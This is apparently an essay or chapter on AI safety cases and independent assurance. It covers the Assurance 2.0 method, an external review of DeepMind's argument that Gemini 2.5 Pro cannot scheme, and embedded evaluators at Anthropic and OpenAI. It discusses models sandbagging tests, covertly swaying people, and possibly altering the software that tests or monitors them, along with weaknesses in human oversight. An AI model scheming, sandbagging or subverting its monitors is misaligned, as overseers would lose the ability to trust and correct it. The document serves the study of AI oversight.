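AMLAS and the BIG Argument mainly help engineers build a safety case. Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also helps reviewers challenge one.

It requires engineers to justify each step in the argument explicitly. In many safety cases, the smaller claims support the larger one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be *deductive*, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. Suppose the shuttle's engineers argue that it will not hit anyone because it stops for people, cyclists and vehicles ahead of it. Even if it does stop for all three, the conclusion does not follow. To make the step deductive, the engineers have to add a *side claim* that these are the only collision hazards. A reviewer can then ask for evidence of the side claim, which is false because a child could run into the side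 of the shuttle.

Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of how well it does so, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

weight = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

Here *P* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *Q* is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle's network detects people in dark winter coats, and the evidence is that it passed a test on summer video. A network that can detect these people might have a 99% chance of passing, and one that can't might have a 95% chance. The weight is then only 0.02, so the test is almost no evidence for the claim. For a test on winter video, the chances might be 95% and 5%, which give a weight of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating these weights, because the probabilities are guesses, but they think it helps to ask informally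 how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

Reviewers then search for defeaters. Some show that the evidence is too weak, as with the summer video. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of near misses at one bus stop. If the engineers can't show that a defeater is mistaken, they must change the system or its safety case. Some doubts will always remain, but someone has to examine them and consciously decide to accept them.

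A reviewer can also build a *counter-case*, a complete argument for the opposite conclusion, such as that the shuttle is not acceptably safe. To build it, she has to look for evidence that the original authors had no reason to collect.

These rules make doubts easier to find but do not remove them. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards on a public road is complete, so the side claim that makes an argument deductive may be the weakest part of the safety case.

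### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm through *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using Assurance 2.0. Six people each worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

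DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic *situational awareness* to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about its own circumstances and can use them. DeepMind cited tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers could not tell exactly which system this argument covered. DeepMind did not specify in its paper whether the "AI model" was the network alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few DeepMind teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind had not set a threshold for severe harm either, so the reviewers chose their own: over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident.

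The reviewers also found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably notice this, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked situational awareness in real use. The model might also have *sandbagged*, or deliberately performed badly to hide an ability, and DeepMind gave no argument that ruled this out.

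### Counter-cases on human oversight and product testing

Barrett and colleagues developed three counter-cases. One set out these doubts about the tests, and another challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the stealthiest employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would also need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this argument.

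They gave three counterexamples, mentioning one at the bank Société Générale only briefly and describing the other two in detail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system made a change without any stealth, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

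Of the reviewers' two examples, CrowdStrike is the stronger, because Knight's loss falls below their own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well oversight stops someone who intends harm. But the CrowdStrike failure refutes the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The comparison with employees has other problems. A model can work faster than a person and may produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of it can share the same flaw. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. If models help write the monitoring software that later oversees them, that software is no longer an independent layer. DeepMind also did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. Without those details,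 nobody can estimate how many of the model's errors the human layer would catch.

The remaining counter-case concerned product testing. A test shows how one version of a model behaved under particular conditions, but not whether the company will deploy that version, whether the testing software works, or whether managers will keep people overseeing the model when this becomes expensive. A model in internal use might also be able to alter the software that tests it. Barrett and colleagues argued that a safety case for a system that could cause severe harm also needs evidence about the organisation. Before Uber's crash, for example, managers had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which no test of the driving software would have revealed.

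### What the DeepMind review established

DeepMind may have written the safety case as a research exercise. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but its safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment, and they judged it as if someone had. If it was only research, the missing system description is easier to excuse. The criticism of the tests still applies, because the tests would be weak evidence in a research paper too.

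The review's main text does not report what DeepMind said about the draft, if anything. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. Their counter-cases show only that DeepMind had not established that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Bloomfield, who helped to create the method, was on the review team. All six members read the safety case separately before the structured analysis began, and between them they noticed many of the problems straight away. They had studied the method the week before, which may have helped, but members with more relevant experience also found problems more easily. Two members tried weighing the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful. A fairer test would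 give the same safety case to a second, equally experienced team that did not use the method.

Timing is another difficulty. DeepMind informally limited its conclusion to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, but the review came out almost a year after the safety case. To influence a release, outside reviewers have to start before the model is finished.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

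In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave judged that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

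An open hazard is an unanswered defeater, so Assurance 2.0 would have required someone to resolve it before approving the case. But another company, QinetiQ, was already the independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done this job properly. An outside reviewer adds a useful layer only if she does the checking and can refuse to approve the result. DeepMind's reviewers had no power over deployment, but they at least published their objections.

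### Interviews with practitioners

Interviews can show whether engineers find safety cases useful and have time to check AI's work. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. Participants said the cases helped people from different disciplines discuss safety, but they also complained of poor tools, a poor fit with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced people.

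For a larger study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), three research teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The practitioners worked in fields such as defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy and government. The teams used a shared list of topics but let each conversation develop differently. They recorded almost 20 hours of interviews, coded the transcripts by theme and compared their interpretations. A language model helped to summarise the interviews, and the researchers checked its summaries.

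The interviews were mostly about AI that helps to write software. Participants at enterprise software companies consistently said that people have to check the AI's output, and that this work is growing faster than their capacity to do it. If so, people can properly check only a shrinking share of the output, as in the *Flow-by-Flow* model.

Several participants thought AI was also making people worse at checking. One said experienced engineers became more productive with it, while junior engineers lacked the understanding to judge its output. A participant at a bank worried that staff who let AI do their thinking would lose the ability to criticise its answers. If that happens, hiring more reviewers will not fully solve the problem, because fewer of them will be good at checking.

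One participant, an engineer who had worked on underwater vehicles, said that his colleagues had made one vehicle more autonomous without repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and an automatic fail-safe stopped it. A software architect working on driver assistance was aiming for one failure in 100 million hours, but said that his field had no tools or methods to support a claim of meeting that target. A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write software and another to write the guards that check it, because otherwise both may contain the same misunderstanding.

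These interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Bosch and colleagues found participants largely through their professional networks, and most came from large organisations. The researchers did not measure workloads, so a participant could have felt overwhelmed by reviews without having more of them to do. A company could find out whether its staff have too much to review by recording how many outputs need review each week, how long a proper review takes and how much reviewing time its staff have.

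### Evaluators inside AI companies

DeepMind's reviewers could not question its staff freely or inspect its internal records. *Embedded evaluators* can do more because they work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had some of this access in a 2025 review of Anthropic, when it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

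In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers know that hidden evidence exists, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

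Outside reviewers can help even before they publish anything. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff found the incident that their own search had missed.

Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

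OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have agreed to carry out pilot assessments at the company. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

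| Evaluator | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can redact evidence |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays for it, and Accenture is a major customer |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope, for six people over four months | Evaluators cannot look beyond the agreed scope |
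| Transluce at OpenAI | On site, to review internal alignment tests | The pilot lasts six weeks |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept this promise. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what it could not examine.

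OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pilot may well fulfill it, because the accord is voluntary and this pledge commits companies to less than Altman promised.

Britain has tried to encourage a wider market for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in this market and estimated that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It used "AI assurance" in the broad policy sense, and firms that specialise in independent assessment made up a relatively small part of the market. The previous government published the roadmap. It is a policy paper, so it gives no assessor a legal right to inspect a company's systems.

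### Expert judgement and self-report

Better access does not guarantee better judgement. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a danger, the outside checks at both companies could miss it too, which would be a common-cause failure.

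Reviewers who set out to find flaws will usually find some, so the number they report is weak evidence of how many they missed. An organisation can estimate the number missed by having two people review a safety case separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so if she also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30. The two found 25 between them, which leaves about five. But some flaws are probably hard for every reviewer to notice, just as some demands are hard for every safety layer, and this makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate too low. The organisation could check the estimate by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many its reviewers find.

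Self-report has different weaknesses. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, up to a quarter of its staff might have disagreed, at 99% confidence.

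A larger survey would not help if staff misjudge what AI can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's researchers randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then and may no longer slow programmers down, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help. Anthropic could test its staff's opinion by giving a sample of entry-level tasks to both the model and new researchers, then having graders assess the results without knowing which are the model's.
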